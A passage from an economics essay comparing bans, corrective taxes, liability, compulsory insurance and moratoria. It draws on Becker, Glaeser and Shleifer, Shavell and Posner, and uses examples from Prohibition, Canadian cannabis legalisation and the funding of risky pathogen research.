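The ban does better than the tax only in the middle row, where nobody pays the tax. Even there, the result depends on Glaeser and Shleifer's assumption that free use is worse than no use. When each use did £50,000 of harm, free use was worth £70,000, so even a tax that nobody paid would have done better than a well-enforced ban.

In the bottom row some firms still cheat. If a conviction is worth £10,000, inspections are worth their cost only when about half the firms are evading the tax, so with many firms evasion settles near that level. This does limited damage. If the fine is £500,000 and inspectors catch one cheat in five, cheating costs £100,000 on average, the same as the tax, so the two firms that value the chemical at less than that don't use it.

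Glaeser and Shleifer argue that using large rewards to strengthen weak enforcement tempts enforcers to bring bad cases and convict innocent people. Simple rules also make it easier for judges and superiors to check the enforcers' work. But simple rules are crude, and people look for ways around them. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks used elaborate swap contracts to borrow abroad anyway.

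This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that breaches of the ban cost nothing to find, which is about right for a shop that sells openly but quite wrong for a still in a cellar. The second is that the costs of investigation and proof are transfers from one person to another, so Glaeser and Shleifer leave them out of net value.

### What it costs to suppress a market

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) drops both assumptions. In its model, sellers hide, and the effort they put into hiding and enforcers put into finding them is a real loss. The main example is illegal drugs.

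The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Demand is elastic if it is above one and inelastic if it is below one. For illegal drugs, Becker and colleagues report estimates centred on about one-half. They warn that the data are poor and the estimates vary a lot. They also note that users of addictive drugs probably respond more to price in the long run.

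A ban works mainly by raising the price. Suppose a unit of some drug costs £10 to make legally. Under a ban, the seller spends another £6 per unit on concealment, and police seize one unit in five. The seller must therefore make 1.25 units for every one sold, at a cost of £20. Each seizure also brings prison time that the seller would pay £80 to avoid. There is one seizure for every four units sold, so this adds £20 per unit sold. Competition brings the price to £40.

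With an elasticity of one-half, quadrupling the price halves sales. Buyers who took 1,000 units at £10 now take 500 at £40, so their total spending rises from £10,000 to £20,000. Competing sellers make no profit on average, so all of the £20,000 goes on production, concealment, lost goods and punishment. The trade therefore uses twice the resources it did before the ban. With an elasticity of 2, sales would instead have fallen to about 63 units and spending to £2,500.

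The police budget follows a similar pattern because it depends partly on the size of the illegal trade. Tougher enforcement takes more police effort per sale. When demand is inelastic, sales fall slowly, so the total cost rises. When demand is very elastic, sales can fall so fast that the total cost falls too.

Now suppose each unit does £30 of harm to other people. The table leaves out policing costs, which would make both bans look worse.

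| | Free sale | Mild ban | Strict ban | Tax of £30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (£) | 10 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Units sold | 1,000 | 816 | 500 | 500 |
| Buyers' spending (£) | 10,000 | 12,250 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Resources used up (£) | 10,000 | 12,250 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Tax revenue (£) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Change in net value (£) | 0 | +1,000 | −5,000 | +10,000 |

The strict ban prevents £15,000 of harm. But the lost units were worth £10,000 to the people who would have used them, and the trade uses up £10,000 more in resources than before. The tax cuts sales by the same amount, but production costs fall and the extra money buyers pay goes to the government.

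The mild ban in the table is the best ban in this example, and it cuts sales by only 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the best tax. A government that counted all the costs would choose either a weak ban or a heavy tax, and the tax would reduce drug use more, even though people usually defend a drug ban as the tougher policy.

If the harm were £20 a unit or less, no ban would be worth enforcing. Becker and colleagues state that, in general, when the elasticity is one-half, a ban is worth enforcing only if the harm is more than twice what the drug is worth to its users. A harm of £8 a unit would justify a tax of £8 a unit but no police action against sellers, even if policing cost nothing.

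Sellers can also evade a tax, but Becker and colleagues argue that a government can use the same threat against tax evaders that it would have used against all sellers under a ban. If police can push the cost of underground selling to £40, the government can set the tax at just under £30. Legal sellers then undercut the underground ones, who close or go legal, and the police have almost nobody left to arrest. A government that wants a higher tax can make the threat stronger. The proof also requires that legalising the drug doesn't in itself attract many new buyers, and Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear.

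It also assumes that police can find underground sellers as easily as under a ban, which Glaeser and Shleifer would dispute. Once some shops sell liquor legally, an untaxed bottle looks much like a taxed one. If this cuts the cost of underground selling from £40 to £25, a tax above £15 will start to drive buyers underground. So Glaeser and Shleifer's result applies to activities that are hard to hide, while Becker and colleagues' result applies to those that can be hidden more easily.

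### Prohibition in the United States

During American Prohibition, from January 1920 to December 1933, the constitution banned the production, sale and transport of alcoholic drink, though people could still drink it at home. Blocker's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006) reports that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of the survivors made industrial alcohol. The ban worked against large plants, but production moved to small domestic producers, and grape growers could legally sell a concentrate that buyers fermented themselves.

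No one recorded how much bootleggers sold, so every estimate of drinking under Prohibition is indirect. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Consumption was much the same just after repeal, so either the ban was no longer reducing drinking by then or habits took time to change back.

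*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that apparent alcohol consumption per person in 1934, the first year after repeal, was 37 per cent of its 1910 peak. The Depression caused some of that fall. Americans also smoked about 15 per cent fewer cigarettes per person in 1933 than in 1929, although cigarettes were legal throughout. Official sales figures also leave out whatever alcohol bootleggers were still selling.

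Other estimates are much lower. A critical essay from the Cato Institute cites Warburton's calculation that alcohol purchases fell by perhaps 20 per cent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. Dills (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared states' death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, and found that constitutional Prohibition reduced them by 10 to 20 per cent. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* allows for other influences on drinking and concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect and may even have increased consumption.

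Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. Deaths from cirrhosis were already falling in the late 1910s, so anyone who compares the 1920s with 1910 credits the national ban with earlier changes. Cirrhosis deaths are also an imperfect measure of drinking, because the disease takes years of heavy drinking to develop and deaths from it barely reflect moderate drinkers who quit. Most plausibly, drinking fell substantially at first and then partly recovered, but how much of the fall the national ban caused is still disputed.

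The estimates fit Becker and colleagues' account of spending. Jacks and colleagues cite evidence that Prohibition raised prices at least fivefold. If so, spending on drink must have risen unless consumption fell below a fifth of its old level, and none of these estimates is that low. At 65 per cent of the old level, spending would have more than tripled. This calculation is rough because nobody has a proper price series for the period. The loss of revenue is better documented. Blocker reports that federal revenue from spirits taxes fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929.

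Prohibition's effect on violence is harder to establish because it could reduce violence or increase it. Less drinking should mean fewer drunken fights, but illegal traders can't sue each other and may settle disputes with guns. Livingston (2016) used city homicide figures from 1911 to 1929 in *Murder and the black market* and found that state bans reduced killings at first but had no measurable effect after three years. A study by Jensen, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found that Prohibition reduced drinking but raised the homicide rate. *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* links a rise in homicide to South Carolina's 1893 law, which banned private liquor sales and left a state monopoly with high prices.

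The estimates are also fragile. Jacks and colleagues compared cities that allowed alcohol sales after 1933 with cities that stayed dry. The first version of their paper reported that repeal cut homicides by 14.7 per cent, but the 2023 revision found no discernible effect.

After the revision, Jacks and colleagues still found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 per cent in cities that allowed alcohol sales again, or about 3,300 fewer urban deaths a year. They attribute this mostly to the end of poisoned liquor. Bootleggers had been redistilling industrial alcohol, and in the mid-1920s the federal government ordered manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that redistilling hardly removes. But repeal probably worsened public health overall in the short run, since the same researchers had earlier linked it to about 4,500 extra infant deaths a year.

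### Cannabis in Canada

Canada ended its ban on non-medical cannabis in October 2018. *Higher risk cannabis use indicators among people living in Canada* lists the new law's aims, including keeping the drug away from young people and restricting the illicit market.

Cannabis use has risen in Canada, but surveys differ on how much. In the government's web survey of people aged 16 and over, 21.9 per cent had used cannabis in the year before legalisation and 24.6 per cent soon afterwards, according to the trade site Business of Cannabis. *A quantitative projection of the net health effects of cannabis legalization*, a study of Germany's reform, cites Canadian figures of about 15 per cent in 2017, 21 per cent in 2019 and 26 per cent in 2024. People may also be more willing to admit to using cannabis when it is legal. To avoid relying on self-reports, Statistics Canada has tested measuring the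 cannabis by-products that people excrete into city wastewater. Subtracting legal sales from the total consumption this implies gives an estimate of the illegal trade.

It is unclear whether legalisation caused the rise. *Cannabis Use and Misuse Following Recreational Cannabis Legalization* describes mixed findings from the United States, where one study found more use among people over 25 in states that had legalised, and another attributed the national increase to a general trend. Comparisons between places at the same time are more convincing than before-and-after figures. *Legalizing Youth-Friendly Cannabis Edibles and Extracts and Adolescent Cannabis Use* reports that the share of adolescents using cannabis rose by 3.8 percentage points more in Canadian provinces that allowed cannabis edibles and extracts than in Quebec, which restricted them. That difference measures the effect of a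 wider range of legal products, not of legalisation itself.

The illegal market has shrunk but not disappeared. Business of Cannabis reports that the share of buyers using legal sources rose from 37 per cent in 2019 to 69 per cent in 2022. The German study's claim that legal supply tends to add to illegal supply instead of replacing it is hard to reconcile with these figures. If 21 per cent of people used cannabis in 2019 and 63 per cent of them bought it illegally, about 13 per cent of the population bought from illegal sellers. Even if use had reached 26 per cent by 2022, the 31 per cent of users still buying illegally would be only 8 per cent of the population. The illegal trade could still be as large as before if those customers were the heaviest users. Four years after legalisation, nearly a third of buyers were still getting cannabis from sellers who paid no cannabis tax.

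None of this tests the heavy tax that Becker and colleagues had in mind. *An update on cannabis products, cannabinoid content, plant type, and prices* notes that cannabis prices fell significantly in Colorado and Oregon after legalisation. A tax designed to replace the price effect of a ban would have kept prices high. Governments that want to win customers from illegal sellers have a reason to keep the legal price low, but a low price encourages use. To avoid this trade-off, they must keep pursuing illegal sellers, which means still paying some of the enforcement costs that legalisation was meant to save.

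### What makes a ban enforceable

Drinking continued under Prohibition after the breweries disappeared, partly because many small producers are harder to watch than a few large ones. When police close a small producer, another can take its place, and almost any household could ferment grape concentrate. Visible equipment also makes a ban easier to enforce, because a neighbour or a rival can report a working brewery without seeing its accounts.

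The other conditions concern buyers, who must have good substitutes and be reluctant to break the law. Someone who can't buy liquor on Sunday can buy it on Saturday, and a factory that can switch to another solvent won't pay a smuggler four times the usual price. Good substitutes make demand elastic, so when enforcement raises illegal prices, total spending on the illegal trade falls instead of rising. A drinker and a bootlegger both want the sale to go ahead, so neither calls the police, but a company with auditors and a reputation to lose may give up a banned product it would gladly have kept using.

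Having few producers and visible equipment helps a tax collector as much as it helps someone enforcing a ban. An inspector who can find every plant can probably put a meter on it, and in Glaeser and Shleifer's model the tax does better than the ban once it is worth enforcing. Low enforcement costs therefore favour a ban most clearly where outsiders can tell whether an activity is happening but not how much. For example, anyone nearby can hear a hunter's shot out of season, but a tax on each deer would require somebody to count the deer.

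## Harms too large for anyone to pay for

Liability needs fewer officials than a tax or a ban. Victims notice the harm and sue, so nobody has to inspect firms that hurt no one. A court also measures harm that has already happened, while a regulator setting a tax has to predict it. But liability deters people only if they can pay, and some activities can do far more harm than those responsible could pay for.

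### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if he can't pay in full for the harm he causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm. He treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because he can't lose more than he owns. On a larger scale, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage.

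Suppose an operator with total wealth *W* would gain *G* from a project that has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. The project has a positive net value on average only if *G* is greater than *pH*. Under liability, the operator pays *H* or *W*, whichever is smaller, if the harm occurs, so it goes ahead if *G* is greater than *p* times that amount.

Suppose a project would earn its operator $10 million (*G*), the operator owns $100 million (*W*), and the project has a 0.1 per cent chance (*p*) of causing $100 billion of harm (*H*). The expected harm is $100 million, ten times the gain. But the operator can pay no more than the $100 million it owns, so it expects to pay only $100,000. It therefore goes ahead, even though the project's average net value is minus $90 million. Liability would stop the project only if the operator owned more than *G*/*p*, which is $10 billion.

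Judgment-proof operators also take too little care. If $1 million of safety equipment would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. But it would save the operator only $50,000 in expected damages, so the operator won't buy it.

The example so far has assumed strict liability, under which the operator must pay for any harm it causes. Courts mostly apply the negligence rule instead, under which people pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). This gives a judgment-proof operator a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose the equipment costs $80,000 and a court would regard buying it as sufficient care. Under strict liability the operator wouldn't buy it, because doing so would reduce its expected payment by only $50,000. Under the negligence rule the operator would buy it, because doing so removes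 the whole expected payment of $100,000. But the operator then pays nothing towards the $50 million of expected harm that remains, so it has even less reason to abandon the project.

Higher damages don't help either. When injurers sometimes escape being sued, courts can make up for it by charging more to those who are caught. If victims can trace only half of all harms to their source, for example, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. But doubling the damages does nothing more to deter an operator that already can't pay the original amount.

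### A charge in advance

A regulator could instead charge the operator the expected harm of $100 million before the project starts. The operator won't pay that for a gain of $10 million, so the project doesn't go ahead. Shavell points out that taxes based on expected harm don't require people to own anything close to the harm they might do. Because inability to pay for the full harm makes liability ineffective, it is a reason to act before the harm happens, with either a tax or a ban.

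A ban also has to work in advance. If the only penalty is a fine after a disaster, it will deter a judgment-proof operator no more than liability does. Inspectors must be able to stop the project before the disaster, or the penalty must be something other than money. Shavell mentions prison, which can deter people who have little to lose financially but is costly to impose.

The charge works only if the regulator's estimate of the risk is accurate enough. If the regulator puts the probability at 0.005 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the charge is $5 million. The operator pays it and goes ahead, and the average net value is again minus $90 million. The government collects $5 million against an expected harm of $100 million.

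How accurate the estimate needs to be depends on the project's break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which its expected harm equals its gain. This is *G*/*H*, or $10 million divided by $100 billion, which is 0.01 per cent. Any higher estimate produces a charge of more than $10 million and stops the project. An estimate of 0.05 per cent would be wrong by half but would still correctly stop the project.

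Wrongly allowing the project would cost far more than wrongly stopping it. Stopping it loses $5 million if the risk is really 0.005 per cent, while allowing it loses $90 million if the risk is 0.1 per cent. A regulator who believes that one of these two estimates is right should stop the project if the higher one has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being correct. A charge equal to the expected harm would automatically stop the project in the same cases.

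A regulator choosing a ban also needs to estimate what the project is worth. A rough estimate is enough only if every project of its kind has a break-even risk far below even the most optimistic estimate of the danger.

### When to regulate in advance

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

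- whether the regulator or the people running the activity know more about its risks
- whether those people could pay for the harm
- whether anyone would sue them
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell thought existing practice broadly followed these considerations. Ordinary accidents are left mainly to liability, while governments regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Victims of pollution may be unable to trace an illness to its source, or the harm may be spread over so many people that no one finds it worthwhile to sue.

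Liability normally costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because nobody pays for a lawsuit until somebody is hurt. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this argument for very low-probability events. The argument is good when the harm is modest, but the expected harm in the example is $100 million, so supervising the operator would be worthwhile even if it cost several million dollars a year.

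A more serious difficulty is that firms know more than regulators about the harm they could do. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumed that each firm knows how much harm it could do but the regulator knows only the average. A single safety standard then makes the less dangerous firms take too much care and lets the more dangerous ones take too little. The best policy is often to combine liability with a lower standard than would be best on its own, because liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to do more than the standard requires. But if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability no longer adds anything, and safety depends on the standard alone.

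A safety standard also doesn't make a firm consider whether to run the project at all. If the law requires the operator in the example to buy the $1 million of equipment that halves the risk, the operator still gains $9 million and goes ahead, even though the expected harm is $50 million. Only a charge for the remaining risk, or a ban, would stop the project.

Governments can combine a tax with liability. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommended relying on liability as much as possible and adding a tax only to make up for the chance that nobody sues. If this approach were extended to operators that can't pay, the tax in the example would be $99.9 million, because the operator already expects to pay $0.1 million through liability. For harms this large, nearly all of the deterrence must come from the tax, so it depends on the regulator's estimate.

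### Compulsory insurance

Under compulsory insurance, the risk is estimated by insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong. The operator pays a premium in advance, and the insurer pays the victims after an accident. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000.

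People with few assets have little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought insurance for $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium would cover liability he would never have had to pay.

Insurance can stop the project in the example by covering only part of the harm, as long as the premium is larger than the gain. That again requires coverage of more than $10 billion.

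| Policy | What the operator expects to pay ($ million) | Does the project go ahead? | Average net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0.1 | Yes | −90 |
| Compulsory insurance for $5 billion | About 5 | Yes | −90 |
| Compulsory insurance for $20 billion | About 20 | No | 0 |
| Charge, with the risk put at 0.005 per cent | 5 | Yes | −90 |
| Charge, with the risk put at 0.1 per cent | 100 | No | 0 |
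| Ban that everybody obeys | 0 | No | 0 |

Insurance can also make operators less careful. Shavell describes an electricity company worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its staff, better training won't reduce the premium, and the company is no longer risking its own $200 million. It may therefore train its staff less well than it would without insurance.

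In that situation, requiring operators to own a minimum amount may work better, although it excludes people who could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst accident. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that has expected losses of about $100,000 but could cause losses of several million. Requiring assets of $2 million would keep out some operators who would gladly have paid the $100,000. For the project in the earlier example, requiring operators to own the full $100 billion would ban everyone except a few giant companies.

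Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. They can insure houses against fire because only a few burn down each year, and the premiums on the other houses pay for the damage. The losses from a pandemic come all at once. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance every year of starting a pandemic that does $100 billion of damage. Fair premiums would total $1 billion a year, enough to pay for one such pandemic a century. But the pandemic might happen in the first year, when the insurer has collected only $1 billion.

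An insurer in that position is judgment-proof too. If it has $5 billion, it can't lose more than that, so it can sell a $100 billion policy for little more than $5 million and still expect to break even. The project would then go ahead even though its policy could never pay out in full. The most extreme disasters might leave no insurer or claimants, so they would add nothing to the premium.

An insurer may also have no past claims to learn from. Suppose the ten laboratories have operated for ten years without an accident. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a year for each laboratory, the chance of that record would be about 90 per cent. If the risk were 0.005 per cent, it would be 99.5 per cent. The record hardly helps to choose between the two figures, even though one is 20 times the other. The insurer would have to rely on models, as a regulator would.

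### Pricing dangerous pathogen research

In 2012, researchers reported creating strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help monitor the disease and make vaccines. Critics feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. The American government stopped funding such work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and commissioned a study from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. The study quantified the risks of accidents but described the benefits only in words.

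*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes a way to decide whether to fund risky research without putting a number on its benefits. Funders would add each project's expected harm to its cost, then judge it against other proposals. Suppose assessors estimate that a virus has a one in a thousand chance of escaping, that an escape has a one in a hundred chance of starting a pandemic, and that the pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, so an experiment that costs $2 million to run would have to be as promising as other research costing $12 million.

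The charge would also favour safer methods by making them cheaper than dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt had observed in notes on the idea that nothing naturally steers researchers away from a dangerous experiment when a safer one would bring the same benefits.

Compulsory insurance could set the price, or a central body could assess the risk and collect the charge. Insurance would require a change in the law, because victims often can't prove that anyone was negligent. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which they blame on badly maintained drains. Nobody could prove which party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and shoppers bore the costs. Insurance also works poorly for deliberate misuse, since a court would struggle to connect a terrorist attack with a published paper. A central body could charge for that risk without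 having to prove a connection afterwards. This is a considerable advantage, because Gryphon Scientific thought the risk of misuse was at least as large as the risk of accidents.

A central body may give in to political pressure, whereas an insurer loses money if it sets its premiums too low. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no working insurance market exists for these risks. Even the largest insurers couldn't pay for a global pandemic, and developing risk models for such a small market might cost more than the premiums would bring in. Farquhar and colleagues suggest explicitly limiting liability and perhaps subsidizing the models.

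The American nuclear industry has used a similar arrangement. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as they could get. By 2017 they also had to contribute jointly to more than $10 billion of further cover, but didn't have to set the money aside. After a single accident, the whole industry could therefore owe money it hadn't saved. Limits on liability also encourage excessive risk-taking, since the operators don't pay for harm above the limit.

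Farquhar and colleagues raise several other objections to their own proposal. It would add paperwork, and research might move to countries that don't charge for risk, although they expect many scientists to prefer staying at leading laboratories. Universities would also face a new expense. The government could offset it with more research funding, but the charge would lose its effect if that funding reimbursed each laboratory for the risks it took.

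The hardest of these objections to answer is that a laboratory has a reason not to report a near miss if it expects to pay more afterward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the price, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. But when disasters are so rare that there are no past claims, near misses are some of the best evidence about the risk, and a price that ignores them will be less accurate.

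### Waiting for information

Regulators who are unsure of a risk can also impose a moratorium while they study it. Suppose the risk of the $10 million project is either 0.1 per cent or 0.005 per cent, and a year's study would show which. Waiting reduces the project's gain to $9 million. The project will then go ahead only if the risk is 0.005 per cent, in which case the expected harm is $5 million and the net value is $4 million.

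| Chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent | Go ahead now ($ million) | Permanent ban ($ million) | One-year moratorium ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.05 | 0 | 3.96 |
| 4 per cent | 1.20 | 0 | 3.84 |
| 50 per cent | −42.50 | 0 | 2.00 |

In the middle row, starting the project now has a positive net value, but waiting is worth $2.64 million more. Economists call the extra amount an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. It exists because nobody can undo the disaster. If the harm were reversible, the regulator could let the project start, watch what happened and stop it if necessary.

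In the bottom row, the regulator shouldn't allow the project on present evidence, but a permanent ban would give up the 50% chance that it is safe enough. A parliament can repeal a permanent ban, but it doesn't have to reconsider one, as it would when a moratorium ends.

Waiting is useful only if it produces information from a source other than the dangerous activity. The American funding pause met that condition, at least in part, because the government commissioned the Gryphon study alongside it. A moratorium with no research programme would leave the regulator no less uncertain, and a year of the activity's benefits would be lost.

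A well-designed charge could have the same effect as the moratorium. In the middle row, the expected harm is $8.8 million, so an operator who pays a charge of that amount and starts now gains $1.2 million. If the operator expects the regulator to revise the charge after the study, waiting is worth $3.84 million to it, so it will wait. But if a rival might take the whole $10 million in the meantime, the operator has nothing to gain by waiting, and a moratorium that applies to everyone can do better than the charge.

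The main argument against waiting is that delay can also do irreversible harm. If research would lead to a vaccine, some people may die during the moratorium who would otherwise have lived. The benefits can be hard to see in advance. When scientists reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later said that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic, and Farquhar and colleagues find it plausible that it brought real benefits. A regulator who counted only the benefits identifiable at the time would have underestimated the loss from stopping the work. In the example, if a year's delay lost half of the project's gain instead of a tenth, the moratorium would be worth nothing in every row of the table, the same as a permanent ban.

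## Why crimes are punished instead of priced

An official who charges a laboratory for the risk of a pandemic weighs the value of the research against the harm it might do. Few people would judge a burglary that way, but Gary Becker, an economist who later helped develop a model of the illegal drug market, did so in the 1960s. His analysis seems to imply that crimes should have prices. Lawyers and economists have given several reasons to reject that conclusion, and some of those reasons apply much better than others to dangerous technologies.

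### A licence for assault

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) treated crime as a kind of external harm. He measured the net damage of an offence as the harm to others minus the offender's gain, and asked how many offences a society should permit. If catching offenders cost nothing and never failed, the right fine would equal the marginal harm, like a corrective tax. If catching them costs money, the fine should cover that expense too.

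The fine also has to make up for the offenders who escape, as damages do when victims can't trace every injurer. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, writes the penalty as *L*/*p*, where *L* is the harm and *p* is the probability of catching the offender and making him pay. Suppose an assault does $1,000 of harm and the police catch one attacker in ten. A fine of $1,000 would cost an attacker only $100 on average, so the fine should be $10,000, which would cost him $1,000 on average. A fine of $1 million would have the same average cost if the police caught one attacker in a thousand. Hiring fewer police saves money, while a higher fine only moves more money from one person to another. Under Becker's formula, the best policy is therefore enormous fines and hardly any police, as long as offenders can pay.

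An attacker who paid in advance would pay for every assault, so a licence for one assault would cost $1,000, the value of the harm. Nobody proposes to sell such licences, even though an attacker who valued hitting an enemy at $3,000 would buy one and net value would rise by $2,000.

Economists wanted to explain why assault is punished instead of priced without assuming, as most people would, that it is wrong at any price. Becker's formula gives part of the explanation. Where the harm always exceeds the gain, the fine should be high enough to stop every offence, so nobody would buy a correctly priced licence. Becker wasn't persuaded by the complaint that fines let people buy permission to offend, because he thought every punishment was a price. Six months in jail might be the price of stealing a car, measured in time instead of money. He also quoted a history of early English law in which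 every kind of wound had its price. Posner suggests that such payments worked because people had little privacy, so offenders rarely escaped, and because an offender's relatives had to pay what he couldn't.

Becker's approach looks much better when the activity might be useful. American law forbids companies to conspire against competition, although critics such as Joseph Schumpeter thought that some restraints of trade made people better off. Becker proposed fining companies for the harm they cause instead of ordering them to stop. Companies would then abandon the restraints that do more harm than good and keep the others, and the public would be compensated for the harm. The government wouldn't have to decide first whether any restraints are beneficial. This is the usual argument for a corrective tax, and it applies just as well when the activity is a crime.

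### Property rules and liability rules

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) say that beginning law students sometimes ask why a robber shouldn't simply pay for what he took. Their answer starts from three ways the law can protect something, such as a house. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the house must offer a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the house without the owner's agreement but must pay what an official or a court decides it is worth, as a government does when it needs the land for a road. An inalienability rule forbids a sale even when both sides want it. For example, the owner can't validly sell the house while drunk, and nobody can sell himself into slavery.

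A $1,000 assault licence would replace the property rule that protects people's bodies with a liability rule, and the official figure would only approximate the victim's real loss. Suppose a house has a market value of $300,000, but its owner has lived there all her life and wouldn't sell for less than $400,000. Under a liability rule, someone who values it at $320,000 would take it and pay the market price, and net value would fall by $80,000. If he had to buy it from her, she wouldn't sell. His willingness to pay the official price shows only that the house is worth more than $300,000 to him.

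Calabresi and Melamed wanted a thief to pay more than the victim's measured loss, even if the police caught every thief. They called the extra amount an "undefinable kicker". It is meant to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

Posner works out how much a thief should have to pay for stealing a jewel worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to the thief. Damages of $1,000 would leave the thief $9,000 better off, and damages of $10,000 would make him indifferent between stealing the jewel and leaving it alone. With damages of $11,000, he would do better to buy it. Moving the jewel to the thief would raise net value, but Posner still wants this to happen through a sale, because outside an invented example nobody knows what the jewel is worth to either of them.

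The argument's weak point is the size of the amount added to the victim's loss. If another thief values the jewel at $20,000, he still gains by stealing it and paying $11,000 in damages, so the damages are again a price. To stop every theft, the penalty must exceed the largest gain any thief could make, which makes it a ban in effect. Calabresi and Melamed don't say how far above the victim's loss the penalty should be, so their argument supports exceeding that loss but doesn't show that the penalty should be high enough to stop every theft.

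This explanation also works only where the offender could have bargained with the victim first. Calabresi and Melamed accept this, and use it to explain why the law treats careless drivers more gently than thieves. A driver doesn't know in advance whom he will hit, so he can't agree on a price for the injury. A factory owner knows roughly whom his smoke will reach, but he may have thousands of neighbours to bargain with. They thought a liability rule was often the best the law could do in such cases.

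### Crime as a way around the market

Posner turned this point into a theory that the main function of criminal law is to stop people from bypassing the market where buying and selling is easy. If someone wants his neighbour's car, it is better to make him negotiate than to let him take it and have a court guess its value. If he has no money, taking the car can't increase value as Posner measures it, because he can't pay the neighbour's price. Thieves would also spend effort on stealing and owners on stopping them, and neither produces anything. Becker had calculated that competing thieves will put about $1,000 worth of time, equipment and risk into stealing $1,000, so a theft uses up real resources even though the money itself only changes hands.

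Most car thieves want money rather than the car itself, and Posner says they bypass the market for honest work.

Assault fits the theory badly, because a man who hits an enemy wants nothing that the enemy would sell. Posner mentions professional boxing as a lawful alternative to battery, and someone who would pay $3,000 to hit a person could presumably find a willing boxer, but no market offers an unwilling victim. Posner replies that pleasure in another person's suffering can't add to a society's wealth, and that the attacker could have found satisfaction in activities that benefit others. This reply stretches the idea of a market a long way. Selling narcotics is the opposite case, because everyone involved agreed to the exchange. Posner admits that economists find such crimes hard to explain unless the trade seriously harms third parties.

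Posner has a better argument about violence, which is that the price people demand for a risk of death rises faster than the risk itself. Many people would accept a small payment for a small extra risk, but the average person would refuse any sum to die on the spot, because he couldn't spend it. If someone would accept $10 for a one in a million chance of death, a proportional price for a one in ten chance would be $1 million, but many people would want far more. Posner concluded that lawsuits might be adequate for the small risks of ordinary driving but not for the large ones that violent criminals impose.

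### Prices and sanctions

These arguments explain why the penalty for a crime should be high, but not how it differs from a very high price. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), which the magazine *Regulation* summarised in 1985, explains what changes when the law forbids something. Cooter defines a price as money that people pay for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. He thinks lawyers tend to see only commands backed by threats, while economists tend to see only prices.

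People respond differently to prices and sanctions because a sanction makes their costs jump at the legal limit. Suppose each ton of smoke is worth $1 less to a factory owner than the ton before, and the hundredth ton is worth $50. If he pays a price of $50 a ton, he emits 100 tons. At $55 he emits 95. Now suppose that smoke is free up to a limit of 100 tons, with a fine of $10,000 for exceeding it. All the smoke beyond the limit is worth only $1,225 to him, so he stops at 100 tons. He would also stop there if the fine were $9,000 or $11,000, but if the government moved the limit to 95 tons, he would cut his smoke by five tons.

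An official who sets a price has to get the amount right, while an official who imposes a sanction has to correctly draw the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. Cooter concluded from this that officials should use prices if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity there should be, and sanctions if they can identify the right conduct but can't measure the harm in each case.

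Assault is an easy case under this rule. A court may struggle to say whether a beating did $5,000 or $50,000 of harm, but it knows there should be no beatings. The three firms that wanted to use a chemical should face a price instead, because each use did the same known harm and the regulator didn't know which uses were worthwhile. Living Economics, a teaching site, adds that prices are particularly efficient when the cost of complying varies widely between people. A single legal limit would then be wrong for many of them.

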